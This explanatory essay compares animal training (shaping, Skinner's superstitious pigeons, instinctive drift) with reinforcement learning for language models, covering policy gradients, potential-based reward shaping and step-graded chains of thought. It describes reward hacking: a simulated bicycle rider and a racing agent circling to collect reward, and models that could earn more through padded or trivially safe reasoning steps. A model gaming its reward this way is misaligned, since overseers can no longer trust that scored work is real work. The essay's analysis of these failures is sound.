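# What animal trainers' experience of shaping, superstition and instinctive drift says about reinforcement learning in AI

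## How animals and AI models are trained by reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of AI methods in which a program tries things, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. AI companies use it in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The name and much of the vocabulary come from the psychology of animal learning, where researchers and commercial trainers had already spent decades studying how food rewards affect behaviour.

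Three findings from animal training are relevant to reinforcement learning in AI. Trainers could teach an animal a complicated act by rewarding small steps towards it, which they called shaping. Animals also picked up rituals that had no effect on whether they got food, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner called superstition. And some well-trained animals went back towards the instinctive behaviour of their species even when they lost food by doing so. The trainers Keller and Marian Breland named this instinctive drift.

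In the Scientific American article *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, a former animal trainer compares reinforcement learning to teaching a dog to sit with praise and treats, and thinks that training an AI system can be much the same. This common comparison seems right in broad terms, but whether the similarity goes deeper depends on what the reward does in each case.

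### Training an animal with food

Training with food relies on the law of effect, whose best-known wording comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, the responses that bring satisfaction, immediately or very soon after, become more firmly attached to that situation and so more likely when it recurs. Responses that bring discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

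Thorndike watched cats escape from "puzzle boxes" to reach food they could see outside. One door opened only after the cat pressed down a platform, pulled a string and moved a bar. A cat new to the box scratched and bit at everything in reach until some movement happened to open the door. Over many trials, the cats gradually stopped making useless movements and their escape times fell, in one example from 300 seconds to six or seven.

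Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to keep. Only observation can establish which states are satisfying, and they need not be good for the animal (his human examples include overeating and drunkenness). The animal also does not have to understand the arrangement. The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that the cats in Thorndike's theory became more inclined to make one response than another through an automatic process, without coming to expect anything.

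Animals learn much better when a reward quickly follows the action. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would learn fastest in the first and almost certainly never in the last. He also thought that the successful movement had to stand out from whatever else the animal was doing. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while clawing at a gap would learn less from the door's opening than a cat intent on the button. Both points concern what computer scientists now call credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions led to a reward.

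Skinner gave the method its modern form and named it operant conditioning, which means changing how often an animal does something by changing what follows it. Earlier psychologists had looked for the stimulus that triggers each act, as a puff of air triggers a blink, but much voluntary behaviour has no trigger that anyone can find. According to Rachlin's *Burrhus Frederic Skinner*, Skinner proposed that the consequences of these acts control them. The Skinner box is a chamber with an automatic feeder and a lever for a rat to press or a disk for a pigeon to peck. Nobody has to carry the animal back to a starting point, so it can work for hours while a pen records every response.

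The contingency is the rule that connects the lever to the feeder. It can be as simple as one pellet for each press, but not every press has to be rewarded. Staddon, in *Behaviorism*, retells how Skinner ran short of pellets one weekend and began rewarding his rats for at most one response a minute. They kept responding, and Skinner and his students studied such schedules for years.

Staddon separates three things that the word "contingency" covers. A reward strengthens a response less if it follows the response only some of the time, if it comes late, or if the animal often gets it without responding. An example of the third is a rat that gets a pellet in three minutes out of ten when it presses a lever, and just as often when it doesn't. Pressing makes no difference to how much food the rat gets, so there is no contingency, however many presses are followed by a pellet. Skinner put pigeons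 in a similar position, with a feeder that ran on a clock.

When the food stops, the learned response declines, sometimes slowly. Psychologists call this extinction. In a 1956 experiment by Guttman and Kalish, pigeons that had learned to peck a lit disk for occasional, irregular food went on pecking for an hour or more after the food ended. Staddon attributes their persistence to the schedule, which had accustomed them to long runs of unrewarded pecks. The law of effect can therefore account for a habit that outlasts its reward by an hour, but it would be hard to reconcile with a habit that grew stronger without reward.

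In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov sounded a metronome shortly before giving a dog food, and after several repetitions the dog salivated at the sound. The dog already salivated in response to food, and now it did so earlier. The food came whether or not the dog salivated, whereas in an operant experiment the animal gets food only after it performs the required action. Skinner described this difference by saying that a stimulus elicits a Pavlovian response, while the animal emits an operant one.

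Operant and Pavlovian conditioning are harder to separate in the laboratory than in theory. An object that an animal handles just before eating also signals that food is near, so most operant procedures include a Pavlovian one. Some of what an animal does with a lever or a token may therefore not be caused by the reward that follows the behavior.

Keller and Marian Breland, former graduate students of Skinner, turned the laboratory method into a business. In 1947 they opened Animal Behavior Enterprises, which trained animals for shows, television and advertising displays. CattleDog Publishing, which reprints their best-known paper, says the firm trained more than 15,000 animals over 47 years. In the paper, published in 1961, the Brelands count over 6,000 individual animals from 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. They had wanted to know whether animal psychology could succeed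 on its own as an engineering discipline. They concluded that it could, although most of the paper concerns animals that stopped doing what they had learned to do.

### Training a model with a number

Computer scientists borrowed from this literature early. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine, in which a pain signal cancels its tentative choices and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. The word "reinforcement" had entered the study of animal learning with a 1927 English translation of Pavlov, and by the 1960s engineers were using "reinforcement learning" for programs that learn by trial and error. Interest then faded. Harry Klopf helped revive it in the 1970s by proposing that single neurons obey something like the law of effect. A group at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, went back through theories of animal learning to check whether his ideas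 were new, and went on to develop much of the modern field.

An early machine shows the principle without any mathematics. In the early 1960s Donald Michie devised a noughts and crosses player made of matchboxes, one for each position on the board. Each box held coloured beads, with a colour for every possible move. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play, or removed them, depending on the result.

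The beads define a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a modern system, a neural network replaces the boxes, and its weights, often many billions of adjustable numbers, replace the beads. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which may be a word or only part of one.

Training goes round a loop. The model produces several attempts at a task, picking each word at random according to its current probabilities. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward. The training program then computes the advantage of each attempt, which is its reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable attempts. Finally it adjusts the weights, so that the actions in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less so. In its simplest form, which Ronald Williams published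 in 1992, the adjustment is:

Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the weights and Δθ is the change in them. The policy gives action a in situation s the probability π(a | s). The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. A is the advantage, and α is a small number that scales the step. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in that situation, and a negative one makes it less likely. Researchers call these policy gradient methods.

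The resemblance to the law of effect is close. Actions with good results become more probable in the situation where they occurred, and better results make for larger changes. Nothing in the formula stands for expecting the reward or wanting it, which also fits Thorndike's account of his cats. (Whether a model receives a reward in the way that an animal does is another matter.)

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, saying "no" eight times and "yes" twice, and only "yes" earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.2, so each "yes" has an advantage of 0.8 and each "no" an advantage of −0.2, and the update makes "yes" more probable. If both answers earn 1, the average is 1, every advantage is zero, and the weights don't change. Subtracting the average, or baseline, removes the reward the model would have got anyway, which is roughly what a psychologist does when asking whether a reward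 is contingent on behaviour.

Suppose instead that only "yes" is rewarded, but the model produces it once in a thousand attempts. About 99 out of 100 batches of ten answers will then contain only "no". Every answer in those batches gets zero reward, so all the advantages are zero and the weights again do not change. Reward can strengthen only what the policy already does occasionally. The same limit applied to Skinner's animals, since an animal has to produce a response before that response can be reinforced. Staddon remarks that Skinner never systematically studied where those first responses come from.

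The formula does depart from Thorndike in its treatment of repetition. Under his second law, the law of exercise, repetition alone strengthens a response, so a mildly satisfying response made often could become stronger than a better one made rarely. The logarithm in the formula counteracts this effect. The gradient of a log-probability equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so the more common an action is, the smaller the push it gets each time it occurs.

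### Text first, reward second

A language model learns a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Developers start with pretraining, in which the network adjusts its weights to predict each next word in a very large body of text. This stage has no reward, because the text supplies the right answer. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, good or bad. Developers usually then train it on sample conversations, so that it replies as an assistant would, before applying reinforcement learning.

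The reward can come from a second model that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An animal trainer has to discover what an animal will work for, whereas a developer defines the reward by writing the scoring rule. Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The simplest methods give every word of an attempt, including the working, the same advantage, even if the check covers only the answer. A remark that contributed nothing to a correct answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

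A model's pretrained prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different behaviours after learning from text and before any reward. This prior determines which behaviours occur often enough for reward to affect them.

An experiment with rats offers a loose precedent for how language models learn first and are rewarded later. In 1929 Blodgett, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, let rats wander through a maze without food for six days before he began to reward them. After a couple of rewarded days they did as well as rats that had found food from the start. Tolman concluded that they had learned the maze without reward. Critics replied that the rats had only lost their fear of the maze, or that something else had rewarded them, such as being lifted out at the end. Staddon rejects the second objection, arguing that anyone willing to invent unseen rewards can never be proved wrong.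 Even if Tolman was right, the parallel is only partial, because the rats explored the same maze in which they later ran for food, while a language model learns from what people have written about nearly everything.

### Two questions for any trained behaviour

A behaviour that an animal trainer or AI researcher reports may raise the reward that the animal or model obtains, lower it, or leave it unchanged. The law of effect easily explains behaviour that raises reward, including behaviour that nobody intended, but it has more trouble explaining the other two kinds.

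To tell whether a behaviour affects reward, we have to compare the reward with the behaviour and the reward without it. The result can depend on exactly how the reward is given. A rat that spins round before every lever press gets less food if each press earns a pellet, because it presses less often, but it may lose nothing if the feeder gives at most one pellet a minute. Similarly, a model that adds a pointless paragraph to its answers loses no reward unless the scoring rule penalises length.

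The other question is whether the behaviour existed before training. Thorndike held that an animal meets any situation with inherited responses until learning changes them, and his cats did not have to learn to claw. Watching untrained members of a species can show which behaviours an animal has before training.

For a language model, "before training" has to mean before reinforcement learning, because everything it does comes from some kind of training. Researchers who have kept a copy of the model from that earlier stage can run it and count how often the behaviour appears, which is a more direct test than most animal trainers ever had. But a behaviour that doesn't appear in a thousand samples may still have a probability of one in ten thousand, which can be enough for it to occur and be reinforced during a long training run.

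## Shaping, in which reward is given for steps towards a goal

Animal trainers cannot wait for a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand attempts, so they use shaping. They start from something the animal already does and reward successive approximations to the behaviour they want, raising the requirement step by step.

Shaping works because behaviour varies. Karen Pryor's *Don't Shoot the Dog* (1999), a manual by a former dolphin trainer, gives the example of a chicken that learns to "dance". The trainer begins by rewarding the chicken whenever it happens to move to the left. Soon it moves left often, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and the trainer now rewards only turns of a quarter circle or more. Once those are common, some turns reach half a circle, and the trainer then requires that much. In the end the chicken makes several fast turns for each reward.

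Shaping greatly shortens the wait for behaviour to reward. Suppose a trick combines three independent movements, and the animal makes each by chance in about one attempt out of ten. It will make all three together about once in a thousand attempts. A trainer who rewards the first movement alone will see it about once in ten. Once the animal makes that movement reliably, it will add the second about once in ten attempts, and once it makes both reliably, it will add the third about as often.

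Zoos use shaping for veterinary care. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* mentions keepers who used it to help obtain blood samples from grizzly bears and chimpanzees.

### A training plan for a dog

In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner described a plan that readers could try at home with a hungry dog, very small pieces of food and a "cricket", a toy that makes a sharp click. The aim was for the dog to walk to a low cupboard and touch the handle with its nose.

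The trainer first teaches the dog that a click means food by sounding the click, tossing a piece of food, waiting half a minute and repeating. The dog will probably start begging, so the trainer clicks only when it has turned away. The click is ready to use when the dog responds to it by going straight to where the food arrives. From then on, the trainer doesn't touch, coax or talk to the dog.

If the dog just sits there, the trainer clicks for any movement, then for turning towards the cupboard. Soon the dog faces the cupboard most of the time. The trainer then stops rewarding it with food for facing the cupboard and rewards it only for moving nearer. In a minute or two the dog is standing close by, and the trainer rewards only movements that bring its nose towards the handle, until the dog touches the handle. If the trainer withholds the reward for too long at one stage, the dog may lose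 what it learned at the stage before, and the trainer has to teach it again. Skinner thought that a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

The trainer rewards each step towards the goal only for a while. The dog gets food for turning towards the cupboard near the start of the lesson but not near the end, although it still has to turn that way to reach the handle.

Trainers use a click because food arrives too slowly. Skinner warned that a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect, and he advised against a whistle because the trainer has to draw breath before blowing it. Psychologists call such a signal a conditioned reinforcer, and trainers often call it a marker. Pryor's dolphins did work to a whistle, though, and a passage in *Follow-up to Julia Wise on "Don't Shoot The Dog"* explains that nobody can get a fish to a dolphin in mid-air. If the fish comes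 later, the dolphin will learn to jump more often, but it can't tell whether the height, the arch or the splash earned the fish. Breland called the whistle a "bridging stimulus" because it bridged the time between the leap and the food.

A marker therefore solves part of the credit assignment problem. It identifies the moment that earned the reward, but not which feature of that moment mattered. The trainer has to make that clear to the animal over many repetitions.

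### How Skinner came to shape by hand

Skinner studied successive approximation in detail in a 1938 book, but he used an apparatus to deliver the food. In *A day of great illumination*, Peterson (2004) concludes that Skinner first shaped a response by hand one day in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. He and his students were working there on a wartime project to guide weapons with pigeons. While they waited for a government decision, they tried to teach a pigeon to bowl.

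According to Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, the new step was to work the feeder by hand. Skinner disconnected the automatic feeder's switch and operated it himself, first when the pigeon looked at the ball, then when it touched the ball, then when it pecked harder. Very soon the bird was knocking the ball all over the compartment. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022) reproduces Skinner's recollection that the result amazed him and his colleagues. It so impressed Keller Breland that he left academic psychology for "the commercial production of behavior".

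Skinner was confident that hand shaping would work long before he tried it. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), a 1937 article gave the impression that Skinner had used it to train rats to press levers, but some forty years later he admitted that he had not done so and had only been sure it was possible. Peterson thinks Skinner probably wrote the 1951 instructions for dogs without having trained one either, though he may have seen the Brelands do it.

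Joseph Roddy, a reporter from LOOK magazine, brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner used the photographer's flash as the marker and followed each flash with a cube of beef. He taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge how high she reached. After twenty minutes Agnes was leaping up the wall.

Peterson attributes some of the success to luck. Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, and he doubts that every breed would have jumped so high so quickly. He also suspects, from the photographs, that the stripes Skinner had put up as a visual guide for himself became targets for the dog. Both points are one psychologist's interpretation of one demonstration, but the first is consistent with how shaping works. The trainer starts with what the animal already tends to do, so an animal with the right tendencies needs less shaping.

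### Rules for raising the requirement

Pryor lists ten "laws" of shaping, and says that some come from laboratories and others from trainers' experience. The first is to raise the requirement within the range the animal already achieves. If a horse clears two-foot jumps, sometimes with a foot to spare, the trainer can raise some of them to two and a half feet. Raising them all to three feet would risk teaching the horse to balk. Pryor also tells of a father who took away his son's motorcycle until the boy's grades improved. The grades rose from Fs and Ds to Ds and Cs, but the father wanted more and kept the motorcycle, and the boy stopped working.

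She also advises training one aspect of a behaviour at a time, because "one reinforcement cannot convey two pieces of information." If a dolphin gets no fish for one splash because it was too small, and none for the next because it went in the wrong direction, the dolphin can't tell what the trainer wants. When the trainer adds a second requirement, she recommends relaxing the first for a time.

Another rule is that before asking for more, the trainer leaves an occasional good response unrewarded, so that the animal doesn't give up when a reward is missing. An animal used to this tends to repeat the response with more vigour when no food comes, which gives the trainer stronger versions to choose from. If the behaviour deteriorates anyway, the trainer goes quickly back through the easy stages. Pryor's remaining laws mostly cover how to plan and run sessions, for example by keeping to one trainer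 for each behaviour and stopping while the animal is doing well.

Laboratory evidence gives less support for going slowly than these rules might suggest. Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues, in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at one place on a strip ten inches wide, then moved the place along. Steps of every size from half an inch to three inches worked, and larger steps moved the pecking further. Moving on after 25 rewards was about as effective as waiting for 400. These results are compatible with Pryor's first rule, since a pigeon's pecks may already scatter widely enough to land on a spot some way off. But once the animal sometimes meets the next requirement, the trainer seems to gain little by waiting longer.

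Shaping doesn't always need human judgement. In *Shaping by automated tracking of an arbitrary operant response*, Pear and Legris had a computer track a pigeon's head and reward closer and closer approaches to an invisible sphere three centimetres across. All three of their birds learned quickly. A head's distance from a point is easy to measure, but it would be harder to write a program that measures how close a chicken is to dancing.

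### The bicycle that rode in circles

Machine learning researchers borrowed the word "shaping", but they usually use it slightly differently, to mean adding rewards for intermediate progress to the reward for finishing the task. Like animal trainers, they do this to help the learner reach the goal, since a program that earns nothing until it succeeds may never succeed.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle while riding it to a goal. They drew openly on behavioural psychology. In their first experiments they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. According to their description, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the rider went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting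 point. It collected reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their own reward function had rewarded the circling, and they went on to solve the problem. The law of effect easily explains the bicycle's behaviour, since riding in circles increased the rider's reward, so the mistake was in how the reward had been set. An agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* later took to circling in a racing game.

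### A bonus that cancels out

Klassen uses a small example to show where the mistake is. Four positions, A, B, C and D, are in a row, with the goal after D. The learner loses 1 point for every move except the one from D to the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move forward between A and D. The alternative in the last column also subtracts 3 points for each move back.

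| Move | Task reward alone | Bonus for forward moves only | Bonus forward, equal charge back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B back to A | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Round trip | −2 | +1 | −2 |

Under the simple bonus, going from A to B and back earns a point. The direct ride from A to the goal earns 106, but adding one wasted round trip raises the total to 107, and a rider with unlimited time can earn even more by repeating the round trip and never reaching the goal. With the equal penalty, the direct ride still earns 106, but a wasted round trip lowers the total to 104, the same 2-point loss as with no bonus at all.

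Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to each move from state s to a next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In the example, γ is 1, and the potentials are 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C, and 9 for both D and the goal. The rider gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so every route from A to the goal earns the same 9 extra points, however long it is.

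The factor γ in the formula makes the cancellation work when later rewards count for less. After n moves, the discounted extra reward adds up to γⁿ times the potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so in a run that never ends the total is the negative of the starting state's potential, which the learner's actions cannot change.

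This leaves the best policy unchanged. The value of an action is the total discounted reward that a learner can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as possible. Adding F lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order stays the same and the best action is still the best. Near-best policies also remain near-best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other kind of added reward may cause a worse policy to receive the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that this converse relies on an assumption about which moves between states are possible, and that Porteus published an earlier version of the main result in 1975.

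The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the best, not that a learner will find it, and a badly chosen potential can mislead the learner for a long time. The most helpful potential for each state would be the reward the learner can expect from there if it does everything right, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train the learner. In practice, designers estimate it, for example from the distance to the goal.

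Some reinforcement learning programs keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that such a program makes the same updates whether it receives the potential-based reward throughout training or starts with estimates based on the potential. Ng's kind of shaping is therefore much like giving the learner good guesses at the start, which an animal trainer can't do.

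### Why the dog does not go in circles

An animal trainer can't easily use the formula. The trainer would have to take back a biscuit whenever the dog stepped away from the cupboard, but the dog would already have eaten it. Trainers can impose small penalties, such as the half-minute of darkness that Skinner gave pigeons for pecking the wrong card, but it would be very hard to make these exactly offset the food.

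One stage of Skinner's plan for training a dog has the same flaw as the bicycle. The trainer rewards each move towards the cupboard but doesn't penalise moves away from it, so a dog could earn food indefinitely by stepping back and forth. The trainer avoids this because the stage lasts only a minute or two, after which approaching the cupboard no longer earns food. The bonus in a reward function usually stays in force throughout training, which gives the program plenty of time to find any loop.

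People who are not trainers seem bad at withdrawing rewards. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked online participants to teach cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Each participant saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a sliding scale from a mild shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats.

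Of the 39 participants in the analysis, 36 gave responses that created at least one loop a dog could repeat for a net reward. For example, many would have rewarded a dog for going back and forth along the path for ever. A six-move tour along the path and back through the garden earned an average net reward of 1.2 points, where a single response could be worth between −1 and 1. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people, allowing half to use only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, and the other half only scolding and praise. The loops were about equally common in the two groups, with 36 of 40 people creating them in the first and 35 of 40 in the second.

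Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. A trainer gives a biscuit for a step along the path to tell the learner that the step was right. A learner that understands this will work out the whole route, but one that tries to get as many biscuits as possible will stay on the path and never reach the goal.

This experiment can be read more charitably, because every move came from a different dog and so nobody had a chance to stop rewarding the early steps. About 16 of the participants rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues allow that these people may have meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later, which would be shaping. The researchers therefore ran further studies, some with a single dog that improved over time and others with learning programs that responded to the participants' feedback, and they report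 the same strong bias towards communication in all of them. Withholding reward for a correct step probably feels wrong to somebody who is using reward to say "correct", which may be why Pryor has to teach it as a rule.

### Curricula of harder tasks

If the important part of shaping is that the requirement rises, its closest counterpart in machine learning is a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The program earns its reward by succeeding at the current task, and once it has mastered that task, the developer gives it a harder one. The reward doesn't need to include a bonus for partial progress.

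Researchers have used shaping to train robots. *Shaping in Practice* (2018) describes a robot leg that learned to hop fast with "training wheels", temporary hardware changes that made learning easier. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a method closer to animal training. A mobile robot began with a set of "innate" behaviours, each a sequence of actions with conditions for starting them, and well-timed rewards gradually modified these until it could perform several different tasks.

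One reason to train language models on tasks of medium difficulty is that these produce larger advantages on average. If a model solves a problem with probability p and only a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a success has an expected advantage of 1 − p and a failure has one of −p. The average size of the advantage is then 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.18 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and about 0.02 when it succeeds once in a hundred. The model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails. Pryor's advice to stay within the range the animal already achieves has much the same effect.

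The baseline also automatically cancels any reward that every attempt earns. A bonus for a sensible first step therefore stops affecting training once the model always takes that step, just as the dog stopped getting food for facing the cupboard. But the model can still learn to collect the bonus repeatedly, because an attempt that collects it more times than the others scores above the average, and training makes whatever that attempt did more likely.

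### Grading the steps of an answer

The marker also has a counterpart in AI training. A developer can have people or a second model grade each step of the chain of thought, instead of spreading one score over all of it, so that a good step gets credit even when the attempt fails. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, written by a neuroscientist, proposes this by direct analogy with the clicker but does not test it.

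A step grade is like a click because it shows where the good work happened. It is also like the responses of Ho's participants, because a grader who marks a step as correct is communicating something about it, while a training program that adds up the marks treats them as a quantity to maximise.

Suppose each valid step earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1. A ten-step solution that reaches the right answer scores 2. A thirty-step attempt that makes true but useless statements and then gets the answer wrong scores 3. If these are the only two attempts, the baseline is their average, 2.5, and the update makes the wrong attempt more likely. Averaging the step rewards instead of adding them stops extra steps from raising the score simply by adding length, but a model can then keep its average high by writing only steps that are too obvious to fail.

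Ng's formula suggests a better scheme, in which the potential of a partial solution is the estimated chance that it will lead to a correct answer, and the reward for each step is the change in that estimate. A step that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.4. Repeating a known fact gets no reward. If a detour lowers the chance and later steps restore it, the penalty and the rewards cancel out.

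The estimate usually comes from another model, and a step that merely sounds promising may raise it. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any potential, including a mistaken one. If the developer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, later rewards cancel whatever a misleading step gained. But this protection works only if the training method credits each step with all the rewards that come after it. If the method credits each step only with its own grade, the misleading step keeps its 0.4 regardless of the final answer.

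## Rituals in animals fed by the clock

A trainer who is shaping an animal gives food only for the right movement. In the 1940s Skinner instead gave pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Most of them developed odd routines. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner compared these to a card player's rituals for changing his luck.

Skinner thought coincidence caused this superstitious behaviour, but later experimenters who watched pigeons for longer found that the birds' routines were much more alike than he had reported.

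### Eight pigeons and a clock

Skinner reduced his pigeons to 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within the bird's reach, usually every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third tossed its head as if it were lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these movements to a noticeable degree before the regular feeding began. He found no clear habit in the other two birds.

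Skinner studied one bird for much longer, feeding it once a minute. Its habit began as a sharp turn of the head to the left. The movement grew more energetic until the bird turned its whole body and took a step or two, and after many hours it was hopping from its right foot to its left. Skinner stood the bird on a drum that recorded each hop. After a meal, the bird waited 10 to 20 seconds and then hopped rapidly until the next one.

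When Skinner turned the clock off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit died out. The hopping came back when he turned the clock on again. He let the hopping die out again and restarted the clock. This time the bird began to walk about the cage, and it never went back to hopping.

### Skinner's explanation

Skinner reasoned that a pigeon is always doing something, so food always arrives just after some movement. He assumed that food strengthens whatever movement it follows, even if the movement had nothing to do with the food, because only the order and timing of the two events matter. The bird then makes that movement more often, so the next delivery is more likely to follow it too and strengthen it further.

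If a pigeon spends a tenth of its time turning, the chance that food arrives during a turn is one in ten. If one such coincidence raises turning to three-tenths of the bird's time, the chance for the next delivery is three in ten, and a second coincidence will raise it again. A bird that happened to be stretching its neck when the first food came would end up with a different ritual.

The process needs short intervals between feedings. A longer wait allows more unrewarded repetitions, each of which weakens the movement. Pigeons also do more varied things as time passes after a meal. Skinner imagined a hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper had gone, with nearly all the birds standing close to it, and another hundred taken after ten seconds, with the birds scattered around the cage. Food every 15 seconds was much more effective at starting a ritual than food once a minute,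 although one bird with an established ritual kept it up at a high rate when Skinner stretched the interval to two minutes.

Skinner claimed only that a pigeon behaves as if its movements brought the food, not that it believes anything. His other human example was a bowler who keeps twisting his arm and shoulder after releasing the ball.

If Skinner was right, different birds should develop different rituals, since chance decides which movement the food first strengthens. The movement that coincides with food most often should also be the one that lasts. His paper offers some evidence on the first prediction and almost none on the second. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner did not report how many sessions the birds had or how closely each movement coincided with the food. The record of the hopping bird is the only numerical data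 in Skinner's paper.

### What the birds did second by second

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behavior in much more detail. Four hungry pigeons received free food under two successive arrangements, one delivering it every 12 seconds and the other at intervals varying from 3 to 21 seconds and averaging about 8. Each daily session had 64 deliveries, and each bird had between 72 and 137 sessions. Simmelhag watched every session and pressed buttons to record which of 16 activities the bird was doing, so the researchers could work out how likely each activity was in each second after food.

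The behaviour settled into two kinds. Soon after a meal, when the next was not yet due, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor, sidestepped along the wall or walked about with their beaks against the ceiling. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities, and they varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird switched to a terminal response, which it kept up until the food came. When food came every 12 seconds, the terminal response began six to eight seconds after the previous meal.

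The terminal response of all four birds was eventually pecking at the wall that held the feeder. Only Bird 29 had a different response at first. It kept its head in the feeder throughout its 26 sessions of irregular feeding, then changed to pecking after the researchers switched it to regular feeding.

The way pecking developed is harder for Skinner's theory to explain than the fact that all the birds did it. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder than on anything else. This was also what they were most often doing when food arrived, so on Skinner's theory the coincidence should have made it permanent. Skinner had expected a pigeon fed at very short intervals simply to hold its head towards the feeder opening. Bird 49 did little except keep its head in the feeder for seven sessions, or nearly 450 deliveries. In the eighth session it abruptly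 changed to pecking at the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. Once the birds had started pecking, none changed to another terminal response during the 45 to 140 further sessions in which the researchers watched them.

The bird had thus given up an action that food had followed hundreds of times for one that food had never followed. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the pecking came from how pigeons naturally respond to food. Pigeons peck at grain without any training. If food comes at regular times, the time since the last meal becomes a signal for the next, much as Pavlov's metronome did, and the bird starts to peck when food is due.

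The irregular feeding schedule allowed a check of this. One interval lasted 21 seconds and none of the others exceeded 13, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds would get nothing for another eight. Two of the birds pecked less during part of that gap, and one of them briefly went back to turning in circles. Their pecking followed the chance of food, as it would if they had learned when to expect food.

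Staddon and Simmelhag did not think this kind of signalling explained everything. It does not explain why the birds pecked at the wall rather than the feeder, or why Bird 29 kept its head in the feeder for so long.

They also gave some birds a real contingency, in which food came only when the bird pecked a lit key at least 12 seconds after its last meal. Two of the birds had already had free food and two had not. The pattern of activities hardly changed, and the birds did not peck more than those that got food for nothing. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the requirement mainly determined where the birds pecked. An experimenter who recorded only the presses on the key would have credited the reward with producing all the pecking. (In another laboratory, pigeons went on pecking a lit key even when each peck cancelled the food.)

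### An argument about white mice

Staddon and Simmelhag had a more general objection to accidental reinforcement. They compared learning to evolution. Some process produces varied behaviour, as inheritance produces varied animals, and reward then selects by eliminating whatever works less well. If food comes regardless of what the bird does, reward cannot select anything. They imagined somebody breeding white mice for 20 generations without choosing them by colour, and then explaining the white descendants by "accidental selection". The mice are white because their ancestors were, and on this view the pigeons peck because it is in their nature.

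The analogy seems to me less than conclusive, some might say, because chance can change a small population without selection.

After one or two food deliveries, a pigeon has no way to tell a coincidence from a cause, so Staddon and Simmelhag accepted that a short-lived superstition was plausible. They objected to the idea that a bird could go on making the same mistake for months.

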